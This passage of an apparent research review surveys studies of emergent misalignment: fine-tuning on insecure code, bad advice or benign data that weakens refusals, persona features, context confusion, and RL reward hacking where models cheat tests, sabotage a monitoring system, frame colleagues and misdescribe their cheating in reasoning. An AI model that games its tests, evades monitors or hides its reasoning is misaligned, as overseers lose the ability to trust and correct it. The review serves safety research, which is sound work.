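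The strongest of the ten features responds mostly to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, so Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Most of the others involve sarcasm, such as long passages of deliberately terrible advice. Turning up the toxic persona feature in the original GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comically evil character, and turning it down in the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. The feature also separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. It became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the models still gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and at 75% for code.

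When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for wrong answers, the misaligned model's written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona or one called AntiGPT. A reward score carries far less information than thousands of written examples, so they suggest that training was drawing on something already in the model.

This is good evidence that persona features can cause misaligned behaviour, but weaker evidence that fine-tuning works only through them. Models trained on different data misbehaved in different ways, and no single feature reproduced any of those patterns. Models trained on faulty code were more likely to violate privacy or mention a desire for control, while models trained on bad advice mostly gave users more harmful advice. The result for code comes from written answers to questions, though it sounds close to a will to dominate. The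 main misalignment score also counted a wish for more power only if the answer was malicious or recommended something illegal or unethical.

Wang and colleagues also reversed the misalignment easily. About 120 examples of secure code brought the model's misaligned answers down to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice brought them down to 0.5%. This fits the idea that the model switches between characters, since relearning a whole set of values should take longer. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that similar rapid recoveries depended largely on response lengths in the two training sets. With lengths matched, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. Quick recovery may therefore be weaker evidence about a model's character than it first seems.

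Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested more directly whether the relevant structure exists before any harmful training. He gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an openly available model, the same text twice, once after describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after describing the speaker as cautious. Because the text was identical, the difference in the model's internal activity reflected the speaker's described character. He repeated this in four subjects, including code, and found that the differences overlapped about 657 times as much as random directions would.

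Nadaf then fine-tuned the model while continuously removing this shared component from its activity. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, whereas removing a random component of the same size changed nothing. Adding the component to the original model, without any fine-tuning, raised misaligned answers to as much as 45.4%. He also found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects caused more broad misalignment than his controls could account for. The character explanation predicts this, because bad answers in one subject might come from someone who is bad only at that subject, but bad answers in four subjects are harder to explain that way.

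Removing the component also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the method doesn't help someone who wants the skill without the character. Some of Nadaf's other results fit the character explanation poorly. The first training step on insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers only about 7% harder than a first step on the same code with an educational request. A first step on harmless chat pointed more closely in that direction than a first step on insecure code did. After 375 steps, the models trained on the educational version gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for those trained on the insecure version. The original contrast between the two datasets, found in GPT-4o, did not reappear in this model, which is probably much smaller.

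### Is it one coherent character?

*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) treats character as a hidden control variable that narrow training shifts, changing behaviour in a structured way across tasks. This suggests the model can still play characters well and only its default has changed. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) notes that the persona selection model doesn't predict how coherent the new character will be, or whether that character fully explains what the model does.

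Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, found signs that models become worse at playing characters after narrow training. They had models answer a moral values questionnaire as each of 100 people, ten times per question, on a scale from 0 to 5. Ordinary GPT-4o gave one of the two extreme ratings 19% of the time. After training on insecure code, it did so 73% of the time, and its answers as the same person varied more between attempts. The models showed no detectable loss on a general knowledge test, so this wasn't simply a loss of general ability. Costa and Vicente think a model can shift to a darker character while its portrayals of all characters become cruder.

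Their control condition matters for anyone who wants to teach a skill, because training on secure code also made GPT-4o's ratings more extreme, at 48%. Across four families of models, the consistency of repeated answers dropped by an average of 60% after secure code and 75% after insecure code, so most of the instability also appeared after training on good code. However, most of the inconsistent answers after secure code moved by only one point, while moves of two or more points were more common after insecure code.

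The model may also be doing more than acting. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) measured which statements models internally represent as true. Training a model to play a character produced fluent performances but changed these representations surprisingly little. Emergent misalignment changed them broadly, well beyond the subject of the harmful training. If that result holds up, comparing the model to an actor playing a villain understates the change.

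### Why models don't learn the narrow lesson

A model trained on bad medical advice could fit its training data perfectly by giving bad medical advice and behaving well otherwise. Soligo, Turner and colleagues studied why models tend to learn to be harmful more broadly instead. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) summarises their finding that the broad solution gives a lower loss, is more stable, and has more influence on how the model predicts pretraining text. In other words, a general tendency towards harm is a simpler way to produce the training answers than a special rule for medicine, which requires the model to learn when to give bad advice as well as how.

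Turner and colleagues had earlier built cleaner test cases than insecure code, using bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. According to Wang and colleagues, models as small as 14 billion parameters in that work gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while staying coherent 99% of the time. Broad misalignment is evidently easy to produce in fairly small models, given the right data.

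Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to reach the narrow solution without adding anything to the data. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice and varied the learning rate during training. In some runs they raised it again after it had fallen, which can move a model from one solution to another. They looked for a run that learned the financial advice at least as well as another run but behaved better in general. The apparent differences shrank as they collected more answers, and they found no meaningfully narrower solution. In most of their comparisons, lower training loss went with more misalignment.

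Changing the learning rate did not produce a narrow solution, which suggests that a developer is unlikely to find one by accident, though one may still exist. The preference for broad solutions was found with harmful answers, so it doesn't imply that training any skill produces a matching bad trait. When the training answers are competent and wanted, the simplest general explanation may be that a competent assistant wrote them, and the model already contains that character.

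### Erosion of earlier safety training

On the erosion account, harmful fine-tuning undoes part of the training that taught a pretrained model to behave, so tendencies it learned from hostile text reappear. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* tests this with three versions of one Qwen coding model: the pretrained version, the version trained to follow instructions, and the instruction-trained version after further training on insecure code. The pretrained and insecure-code versions assigned similar probabilities to an answer in which the model wishes it could kill dangerous people, and the instruction-trained version assigned it a much lower one. After "I wish I could", the instruction-trained version favoured words like "help" and "provide", while the other two also gave noticeable probability to "control" and "erase".

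Schreiber and Goldstein found that models which started out better aligned lost more alignment when trained on insecure code (r = −0.60), as one would expect if training removes something those models had more of. They caution that the correlation may only reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning.

Other results are hard to explain by erosion alone. The pretrained model in the original experiments became misaligned in the "Assistant" role, although it had no safety training to lose. Helpful-only models, which never learned to refuse, also became broadly misaligned when Wang and colleagues trained them on wrong answers. And training on harmful data doesn't simply return a model to its pretrained state. Zhang and colleagues compared models trained this way with their pretrained versions question by question and usually found different distributions of scores, with an average correlation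 of around 0.3 in most comparisons.

Erosion has better support as an explanation of weakened refusals. Reddy and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers picked 100 harmless training examples because they pushed the model's parameters in roughly the same direction as harmful ones would. After training on them, attempts to get past the model's refusals succeeded more than 70% of the time, compared with 13% after training on 100 random examples. The selected examples were disproportionately lists, bullet points and mathematics questions. The model became more permissive, but the result doesn't show that it had become hostile when nobody was attacking it.

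### Similarity between training data and test prompts

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that the spread looks mysterious only because people judge similarity by subject. The model's internal activity may be similar for a question about making money quickly and one about medical advice. Before any harmful training, the researchers averaged the model's internal activity on the training prompts and measured how far each of 822 ordinary user prompts lay from that average. They then trained the model on the harmful data and had another model grade how evil its answers were.

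Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, nearer prompts drew more evil answers after training. The rank correlation between distance and evil averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the same models before harmful training. This strong correlation is for averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, measured at whichever layer of the model gave the best result. Individual answers will be much harder to predict. Li and colleagues also kept only prompts that could plausibly receive an evil answer. Their result agrees with the finding on inoculated models described earlier, where similarity of hidden states predicted which prompts would revive the suppressed behaviour.

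The format of the training data also matters. Li and colleagues wrote the same content either as advice or as code, for example by turning a bad medical answer into a function that returned it. The code version produced about half as much misalignment on average. A user's open question is more like a request for advice than a request for a function, which may be why training on bad advice generally causes broader misalignment than training on insecure code.

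Li and colleagues dispute the idea that all misaligned models share one internal direction of misalignment. Soligo, Turner and colleagues had reported such a direction, with similarities mostly above 0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical. In an OLMo model, Li and colleagues found a similarity of 0.77 between the directions from training on medical advice and on financial advice, but −0.04 between those from medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made its misalignment worse. Findings about one kind of harmful data may therefore not apply to another.

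Li and colleagues also compared harmful fine-tuning with telling a model to be evil. Unlike fine-tuning, the instruction had similar effects on prompts close to the training data and prompts far from it. Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning does not switch the model to an evil persona. This result rules out a complete switch, but the model might still take on a malicious character more readily when a prompt resembles the training data. Marks and colleagues' account explains why the behaviour that spreads is harmful, and the distance measure explains where it appears, so the two are less opposed than Li and colleagues suggest.

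### Overtraining

To find out when the misalignment appears, Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 openly available models from four families on insecure code and on secure code, twice each, and saved copies along the way. They counted a model as misaligned when its insecure version did significantly worse than its secure version on their 240 unfinished sentences. Only two of the 12, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed the effect in both runs, and three more showed it in one. The two consistent models both have more than 200 billion parameters, and larger models were generally more affected (r = 0.67).

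In the seven runs where misalignment appeared, the models had usually learned the task first. For each run, the researchers looked for the last saved copy that was not significantly more misaligned than its secure-code counterpart. On average, those copies had learned 93% of the insecure-code task. Five had learned more than 90%, and the other two had learned 75% and 87%. Training could stop after 8 of 40 steps in both DeepSeek-V3.1 runs, when the model had learned 93% of the task in one and all of it in the other.

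OpenAI doesn't let customers save copies of GPT-4o during fine-tuning, so for that model the researchers cut the learning rate to 3% of its default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. The result is hard to explain with a literal reading of the character arithmetic, because the data, and hence the evidence about the Assistant, had not changed. It is much less surprising if the arithmetic includes a learning rate.

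The 93% is an average of only seven runs, and a copy counts as safe when the test fails to detect a difference, which is weaker than showing that there is none. Not all the early copies withstood prompts designed to bring out misbehaviour. DeepSeek-V3.1, stopped early, did about as badly as the copy trained on secure code, but the early copy of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one.

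Early stopping was much less effective for models trained on bad medical advice. All 12 became misaligned, typically after about 39% of the training progress, and none could keep 90% of the task performance while avoiding misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein think this is because reckless advice about patients is already close to what their test measures, so learning the task nearly amounts to failing the test. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding, mostly on bad advice, that misalignment rises as training loss falls. Early stopping therefore seems to work well only when the harmful habit is far from the behaviour a developer wants to protect.

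### What to expect from a skill taught without malice

Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 exercises in which an authorised tester asks for a working attack on a test network. Each time, the model provides one and honestly describes what the attack does.

On the character account, very little should change in the model's wider behaviour, because a helpful security professional would give exactly these answers. But the probability in the worked example stays at 1% only if both characters are equally likely to give the answer. Both criminals and professionals write attack code in pretraining text, and a model may associate fluent attack code slightly more with criminals. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the malicious character is 1.2 times as likely to give each answer. Twenty independent examples would then raise the probability from 1% to about 28%. Real examples are not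 independent, as explained above, but the calculation shows why a legitimate request may reduce the shift without removing it. It also suggests countering the shift by including details that a professional would supply and a criminal would not, such as advice on repairing the flaw.

The character account may also be less reliable when the skill is new to the model. Marks and colleagues expect it to work best when later training mainly draws out what pretraining taught, and less well when that training teaches more from scratch. They saw no such weakening during 2025, when developers greatly expanded later training.

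Erosion would cause more damage, and of a different kind. If training on anything gradually displaces earlier lessons, honest exercises will also weaken refusals, and the effect should grow with more training unless the developer keeps rehearsing good behaviour alongside it. Nadaf's measurement on harmless chat fits this, as do some of Costa and Vicente's data. On a 0 to 100 alignment scale, training on secure code lowered Qwen3's score from 93 to 82 and Qwen3.5's from 89 to 84. The scores of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did not fall. Costa and Vicente trained the two pairs through different services and with different methods, so the models may not be the reason for the gap. Secure code is also only a rough stand-in for an attack skill, since these models could already write it.

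If similarity is what matters, the developer should test the model on requests that resemble the training data. The model might become more willing to attack networks when a request only resembles an authorised one, including when the authorisation is missing or forged, and still answer questions about marriage and dinner guests as before. As with conditional misalignment, the standard questions would miss the change.

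On the overtraining account, the main risk is long training, which hard skills require. Schreiber and Goldstein's models learned to write insecure code within a few dozen steps because they already knew how to program. Learning to break into a defended network takes far more practice, so the side effects may appear by the time the model has the skill. Schreiber and Goldstein's figures can't settle whether honest skill training has such side effects, because they subtracted the change in a model trained on secure code, which removes any drift caused by learning a harmless skill.

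Training copies of one model on the same authorised exercises for different lengths of time would help to separate these possibilities. If only refusals weakened, and did so steadily, that would favour erosion. Misbehaviour only on requests that resemble the exercises would favour similarity. Hostile answers to unrelated questions would mean that even attack code written for legitimate purposes somewhat suggests a hostile author.

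## Does training on harmless or plainly scored tasks leave a model's values unchanged?

If the erosion account is right, even harmless examples should weaken a model's refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues saw this happen more than a year before the insecure-code experiment. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small version of Meta's Llama-2. They gave the models 330 harmful instructions, based on uses the two companies prohibit, and had GPT-4 score each reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness.

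Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten openly harmful examples, at a cost of under $0.20, made it carry out nearly any harmful instruction. Training on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of ordinary instructions and answers, also made models more willing to carry out harmful requests, though to a lesser extent. Qi and colleagues suggested two possible causes. The new examples might overwrite what the model learned in safety training, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Or, since nearly every example shows the model doing what a user asked, practice in being helpful might work against earlier practice in declining. Either cause would change the model's permission, in the sense used here, without giving it a new aim, and would leave open whether anything else had changed.

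### How much harmless training weakens refusals

In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on 100 Alpaca examples. Before this training, the models complied with none of the requests in HEx-PHI, a standard set of harmful instructions. Afterward, they complied with more than half. When the researchers instead chose the 100 examples whose training signal conflicted least with the models' safety training, compliance rose less than with random examples but still exceeded 52%.

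That experiment adjusted every parameter, whereas *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) trained only a small add-on to each model, in one pass over Dolly. Three openly available models then scored between 0.20 and 0.30 for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1, well above their scores before training. Pruning some of the models' parameters before training lowered the resulting scores by 32% to 88%. Since pruning limited the damage and Dolly contains little that could teach a model to give harmful answers, harmless training probably reopens a route to such answers that the model already has.

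Schreiber and Goldstein present a 6.51% rise in harmful responses as a general effect of fine-tuning, and credit the figure to an author named Rim. It comes from *When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025), where RIM stands for "reasoning-induced misalignment". The result is also narrower than they imply. Yan and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on mathematics problems and measured how often they complied with harmful requests. The 6.51 is the average rise, in percentage points, for the four "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every piece of text, after training on one set of word problems with worked solutions. The rises ranged from 0.29 points for OLMo2-1B to 11.28 for Mistral-7B. The four "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters at a time, had an average rise of 3.60 points, nearly all of it from one model.

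In a control experiment, the models trained on the same problems but only had to copy text from them. Harmful compliance changed by −0.05 points, compared with a rise of 5.27 when the reasoning was included. The rise therefore came from something in the worked solutions, not from reading and writing mathematics. The researchers suspected shortcuts in the reasoning, such as looking for confirmation of a first guess or settling for part of what the instructions required. They had another model rewrite a set of long solutions to include these shortcuts, and made a second version without them. After training on the version with shortcuts, all eight models complied with more harmful requests, and the dense models' compliance rose by 12.85 points on average. After training on the version without shortcuts, five of the eight complied with fewer.

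One model, Mixtral, had compliance that was still 29 points higher after training on the cleaned version, so shortcuts can't be the whole explanation. Still, neither version contained harmful information, and they differed mostly in their manner of reasoning. Training on a dataset can teach a model a habit that nobody meant to include, and that habit can affect how the model handles requests unrelated to mathematics.

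Where developers look for the change also matters. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, wrote 1,000 harmless examples in English, translated them into eight other languages, and fine-tuned six small models on each version. They then tested the models with 440 harmful requests, in English and in the training language. Google's Gemma-3-1B complied with 30.2% of the English requests before training. After training, it complied with 65.5% if the examples were in English, 72.0% if they were in Portuguese, and 76.8% if they were in Hindi. A gentler training setting reduced these figures to between 37% and 45%, still above the original 30.2%.

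The larger Gemma-3-4B barely changed when the researchers trained and tested it in English, but after training in Portuguese it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese. A developer who tested only in English would have missed this increase. Scores on a short general-knowledge test were not a reliable warning sign either, because compliance rose both in some models whose scores fell and in others whose scores improved. All six models had 4 billion parameters or fewer, and the three larger ones generally changed less than the three smallest, so the results may not apply to the models that governments and large companies use.

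### Compliance, incoherence and new aims

Most of these papers call what they measure "misalignment" or "safety degradation", but these terms can cover three kinds of change. Weaker refusals change only a model's permission, meaning which requests it will carry out. Lost competence changes its capability, which can raise or lower a safety score. Only new harmful aims would change its disposition.

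A model can appear safer after fine-tuning because it has become less competent. Hawkins and colleagues found that Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model they tested, complied with 83.2% of harmful English requests before training in Hindi and only 36.5% afterwards. On a safety ranking, it would have improved more than any other model. But it also complied with fewer harmless requests, and the researchers suspect that training had damaged its general competence. Testing harmless requests alongside harmful ones can detect this, since a model that has become more careful should still help with the harmless ones.

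Incoherent or ignorant answers can also look malicious. For *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, a class project at Georgia Tech, students fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on ordinary datasets about medicine, finance, customer support, cybersecurity and fiction. They graded the models' answers to the same 48 pre-registered questions that Betley and colleagues had used, with the same method, and at first the harmless data seemed to have produced emergent misalignment. When they read the answers, they found that the model trained on fiction had replied to a beginner's question about scuba diving with a rambling story. The model trained on customer support had told a user that a metal rod in one hole of an electrical outlet was safe, which the students attributed to ignorance about outlets. In a related test, models trained to write database queries answered personal questions with database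 queries.

The students rewrote the judge's instructions to describe each dataset and to tell the judge to ignore answers that had only drifted into its subject or style. Most of the apparent misalignment went away. They concluded that the finance and fiction datasets had left traces of misalignment on certain kinds of question, and they didn't single out the cybersecurity dataset. The cybersecurity result is encouraging for anyone who wants to teach models security skills, but it is weak evidence. The students' model had 4 billion parameters, and Schreiber and Goldstein found with insecure code that models of that size are among the least likely to show emergent misalignment. The dataset also consisted of questions and answers about security, not practice in breaking into systems.

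So ordinary fine-tuning often makes models refuse less, and sometimes makes small models worse at everything. These studies show little sign that it gives models harmful aims, but it can make them behave harmfully even without a harmful request or a malicious character.

### Right conduct carried into the wrong setting

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, tested whether training a model on conduct that is proper in one context would lead it to do the same where it is wrong. For example, a model trained to choose which farm animals to breed by sex, a normal practice, might also choose which job applicants to interview by sex, which is discrimination. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, write 1,000 training examples in each of three areas where some conduct is proper, and 1,000 matching test questions where the same conduct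 would be wrong. A judge model removed the few training examples it considered misaligned. The researchers then fine-tuned four small open models and counted misaligned answers before and after.

| Conduct in the training examples | Subject of the test questions | Misaligned before training | Misaligned after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting animals by sex in farming and breeding | Equal treatment of men and women | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
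| Keeping and sharing research data or open code | Personal data, such as that of app users | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Describing dangerous acts factually, such as animals leaping from cliffs | People's physical safety | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |

Bakman and colleagues call this context confusion. The wide range in the last row comes from the two Llama models, which already did badly on physical safety and rose by only about 6 points. The misbehaviour stayed narrow, and no fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to the eight standard questions more than 2% of the time. The three kinds of misbehaviour corresponded to nearly unrelated directions inside the models, so the models had not acquired a shared "evil" trait. The model carries over the specific behaviour it learned, rather than the broad hostility that a familiar-looking prompt brings out in conditional misalignment, so a general alignment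 test will usually miss the problem.

The researchers' explanation begins with the original model, where a training question and its matching test question produce similar internal activity. Suppose one layer of the model multiplies its input *h* by a table of parameters *W*. If training changes the table by Δ*W*, the layer's output for a given input changes by *h*Δ*W*. For two inputs, the difference between these changes is

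$$h_1 \Delta W - h_2 \Delta W = (h_1 - h_2)\,\Delta W$$

If the inputs for two questions are nearly the same, training that changes the response to one will change the response to the other in nearly the same way. Real models are not this simple, but Bakman and colleagues found that training and test questions did shift in similar directions. When they suppressed the shared component during training, misalignment fell in most settings, though the models also learned the training answers somewhat less well.

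Because GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the test questions to mirror the training ones, the percentages show what can happen and probably exceed what would happen by accident. Rewording the test questions lowered the rates but left them well above the starting point. To look for the effect in an existing dataset, the researchers picked 391 Dolly questions that ask for a choice between options, such as which vehicle to avoid if one doesn't want to risk a flat tyre. Models trained on these gave more discriminatory answers than models trained on 391 random Dolly examples when asked questions such as which applicant to avoid if one doesn't want an unreliable employee. However, a question that lists immigrants and disabled people as the options already prompts a prejudiced answer, so part of that increase is closer to compliance than to disposition.

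### Skills that are proper only with authorisation

Context confusion matters a good deal for offensive skills, because whether their use is proper often depends on facts outside the task. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to attack its systems, uses the same commands as a criminal hacker but has the owner's permission.

If the authorisation is always valid in the attack exercises imagined in the previous section, a model could fit them by learning to attack when the owner has agreed, or by learning to attack when someone asks. Both rules give the same answer to every example, so the training loss does not favour the first. Which rule the model follows later will depend on what it already knew and which rule is easier to learn. An unauthorised request will also tend to look very much like an authorised one, and Bakman and colleagues found that behaviour spreads under that condition.

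*Self-Jailbreaking* found that after harmless training in mathematics or programming, reasoning models talked themselves into complying with harmful requests. When asked for a strategy to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, one model reasoned that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, although nothing in the request said so. A model that has learned that authorisation makes an attack acceptable may therefore be able to convince itself that an attack is authorised. Training for offensive security work also necessarily includes many requests that an ordinary model would refuse. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) studies a milder case. It trains a model to answer harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses, and examines when this new willingness extends to harmful requests.

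Bakman and colleagues found that adding up to 4,000 general safety examples to 1,000 training examples on research data didn't reliably reduce the privacy problem, but adding 50 examples of correct behaviour with personal data brought misalignment down to its original level. A few correct examples in the prompt also helped a great deal, while a general instruction to pay attention to context helped a little with privacy and sometimes made the other two areas worse.

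Their main worry is that developers won't know in advance where a behaviour will spread. Training on authorised attacks carries at least one obvious risk, which is that the model may also attack without permission. The developer can write a version of each exercise in which the permission is missing, forged, out of date or for a different network, and train the model to decline it. That should teach the model to attack only when it has permission, though none of these studies tested this on security tasks. It would help less when the spread is harder to foresee, as when a model learns from attack exercises to hide its activity from administrators and then does the same during routine maintenance.

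### When training rewards a passing score

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, so there may be no harmful text to remove from the training data. Even a seemingly neutral task like writing programs scored by automatic tests can reward cheating, because the tests only check whether a program passes.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated tests, including tests of sabotage and of framing a colleague. The coding tasks came from Anthropic's actual training of Claude, which outsiders can't inspect, so Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the work with openly available models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

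The researchers used reinforcement learning to train models on hard programming problems that could be cheated in three ways. A model could redefine equality so that every comparison came out true, end the program with a success signal before the tests ran, or alter the test report to say "passed". Some models were told about these tricks in the prompt and instructed not to use them. Others first trained on about 70,000 invented documents, such as blog posts and news articles, that described the tricks, and then received no hint during the coding tasks. For comparison, the researchers ran the same reinforcement learning with the tricks disabled.

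The table shows some of the more misaligned runs. The overall score is the average across six tests, of which the table includes three.

| Model | Source of knowledge about the tricks | Overall score | Questions from Betley and colleagues | Disrupting a monitoring system | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 6.4% | 1.2% | 7% | 27% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Prompt | 4.1% | 1.3% | 18% | 4% |
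| Olmo 7B, first run | Documents | 12.8% | 2.5% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | Documents | 6.3% | 2.1% | 9% | 25% |

These models gave few hostile answers in conversation. Most of the rise came from sabotaging a monitor or framing a colleague, which the general questions would hardly have revealed. In the runs with prompts, most of the models did worse on these two tests than models trained with the tricks disabled.

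The effect is real but varies across models and training setups. GPT-OSS 120B, the largest model, showed almost no increase in misalignment in the prompted runs, and both GPT-OSS models failed to learn the tricks from documents alone. When Golechha and colleagues accidentally combined the documents with the prompts, GPT-OSS 120B became significantly less misaligned. Two models became more misaligned after reading the documents, before any reinforcement learning, which MacDiarmid and colleagues had not seen in their models. The highest-scoring Olmo 7B run is weaker evidence than its score suggests, because its comparison model also drifted slightly towards misalignment although it could never cheat.

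Misalignment can also spread without reinforcement learning. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Taylor and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of reward hacking that contained no harmful content, and this too produced emergent misalignment. The effect was stronger in larger models and weak or absent in Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. In both Taylor's data and Anthropic's, removing harmful subject matter wasn't enough to keep the training neutral, because the answers were still dishonest.

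### What the model learned besides the skill

A little arithmetic shows how strongly such training can favour cheating. Golechha and colleagues gave one point for presenting the reasoning in the right format and four more for passing the tests. If a correctly formatted attempt passes with probability *p*, its expected score is

$$1 + 4p$$

The training used problems that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of the time. An honest attempt earns 1.2 points on average, while a trick that worked 95% of the time (an invented figure) would earn 4.8. The model therefore gets far more practice in cheating than in solving hard problems. In the runs where the prompt prohibited the tricks, it also practices disobeying an instruction. So the training teaches something about how to treat the people who set the task, in addition to whatever it teaches about programming. On the previous section's character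 account, the obvious conclusion is that the Assistant is a character who cheats.

How a model reasons about cheating seems to affect how misaligned it becomes. In some runs, Golechha and colleagues penalised the model for moving too far from its original outputs. The penalised models still cheated, but their written reasoning more often misdescribed the cheating as a proper attempt to solve the problem, and they showed less misalignment than models that reasoned openly about the trick. The researchers suggest that the penalised models may have memorised the trick instead of working it out each time. If so, memorised cheating could lead to less misalignment than cheating the model reasons through. But the lower misalignment came with more misleading written reasoning, which is a serious problem for anyone trying to supervise the model.

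Training may also teach a model a general habit of pursuing the score. *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks* found that models which exploit flawed scoring in training sometimes go on to exploit flaws in new settings. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, calls the underlying motive fitness-seeking, a family of motives centred on doing well in training and evaluation. Its author argues that such a model would in many ways be safer than one with an ambitious plan, because its desires are usually easy to satisfy, different copies of it don't share a goal, and its cheating tends to be noticeable at first.

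The same essay lists ways the model could still be dangerous. It might produce work that looks good only where someone can check it. Its motives might change during long deployments. Other people seeking power might easily bribe it. The author describes the analysis as speculative, and it goes well beyond what the coding experiments measured. But it identifies a harmful disposition, distinct from both loyalty and a will to dominate, that plain scoring could produce unintentionally.

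Developers can respond with inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt permits the shortcut, so taking it is no longer disobedient. They can also write better tests. These could, at least in principle, close the loopholes in a programming task, but a score based on human reactions, as in persuasion training, is harder to protect from exploitation.

### What a clean result would look like

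To show that training in a skill leaves a model's values alone, an experimenter would have to teach a skill the model really lacked and then compare three copies: the original, one trained in the skill, and one given the same amount of training on something unrelated. Write D for the rate of some harmful behaviour in each copy. The total change splits into two parts:

$$D_{\text{skill}} - D_{\text{original}} = (D_{\text{skill}} - D_{\text{control}}) + (D_{\text{control}} - D_{\text{original}})$$

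The first bracket is the effect of the skill, and the second is the effect of further training of any kind. Schreiber and Goldstein's method measures only the first, while studies of harmless datasets mostly measure the total. A clean case of unchanged values needs both effects to be close to zero, because if they cancelled out, a different amount of training might produce a net change.

To check for the failures already described, testers would need harmful and harmless requests in every language the model will use, so they can tell whether it has become more permissive or just worse overall. They would also need broad questions, some worded plainly and some written to resemble the training data, and the trained task with the authorisation removed. For reinforcement learning, they would have to check that the model earned its scores honestly, since a rising score alone can't show that. The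 training examples should also come from a trustworthy source. Bakman and colleagues point to research on "subliminal learning", in which a model picks up a misaligned model's traits by training on its outputs, even when the outputs have nothing to do with those traits.

A result of zero is also weak evidence unless the sample is large. If a behaviour never appears in *n* independent answers, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Bakman and colleagues asked the eight standard questions 50 times each, which makes 400 answers, so even if none showed the behaviour, the rate could still be 0.75%. A model that misbehaved at that rate would do so about 7,500 times in a million tasks. The true uncertainty is larger, because 50 answers to one question reveal little about other questions.

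The experiments so far only partly answer this question. The copying exercise of Yan and colleagues left harmful compliance almost unchanged, but it taught no skill. Their cleaned solutions are more promising because they gave practice in a real skill, and five of eight models became less willing to comply with harmful requests. However, Mixtral became much more willing, and the researchers measured only compliance. The runs by Golechha and colleagues with the tricks disabled come closest to plainly scored training on a hard task, and the drift there was slight in one model. But those runs used ordinary programming tasks, so the result may not hold for training in cyber offence, where even an honest solution is a working attack.

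## Is removing a model's refusals the same as giving it harmful aims?

Most of the studies of harmless training counted how often a model carried out harmful requests. These counts measure how readily the model complies, and are weak evidence of what it would do if nobody asked for anything harmful.

Armed forces have reason to care about the difference. A soldier may need to know how a terrorist group plans its attacks in order to stop one, and a model that won't discuss the subject can't help him. But if removing the refusals also made the model hostile, the army would have a much worse problem than a model that refuses to answer.

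If removing a model's refusals were the same as giving it harmful aims, models that stop refusing would also turn hostile, and vice versa. There is evidence on both points.

### Hostile models that still refuse

The first insecure-code model still refused the napalm request but gave hostile answers to harmless questions. For comparison, Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned some models to accept harmful requests, and these behaved differently from the insecure-code models. So removing refusals alone does not explain the hostility.

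Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured refusals and misbehaviour in the same models in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets meant to cause emergent misalignment, producing 104 models. They tested each one for eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, using up to about 400 questions per behaviour and leaving out questions on the subject of its training data. Averaged over the 13 datasets, the refusal rate changed by at most 6.3 percentage points for each of the eight starting models, and it rose for three of them.

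Deception rose substantially in seven of the eight. Because some models already deceived often before the training, Domingues and colleagues expressed each rise as a share of the room left for one. If *r* is the rate of a behaviour, the shift is

$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

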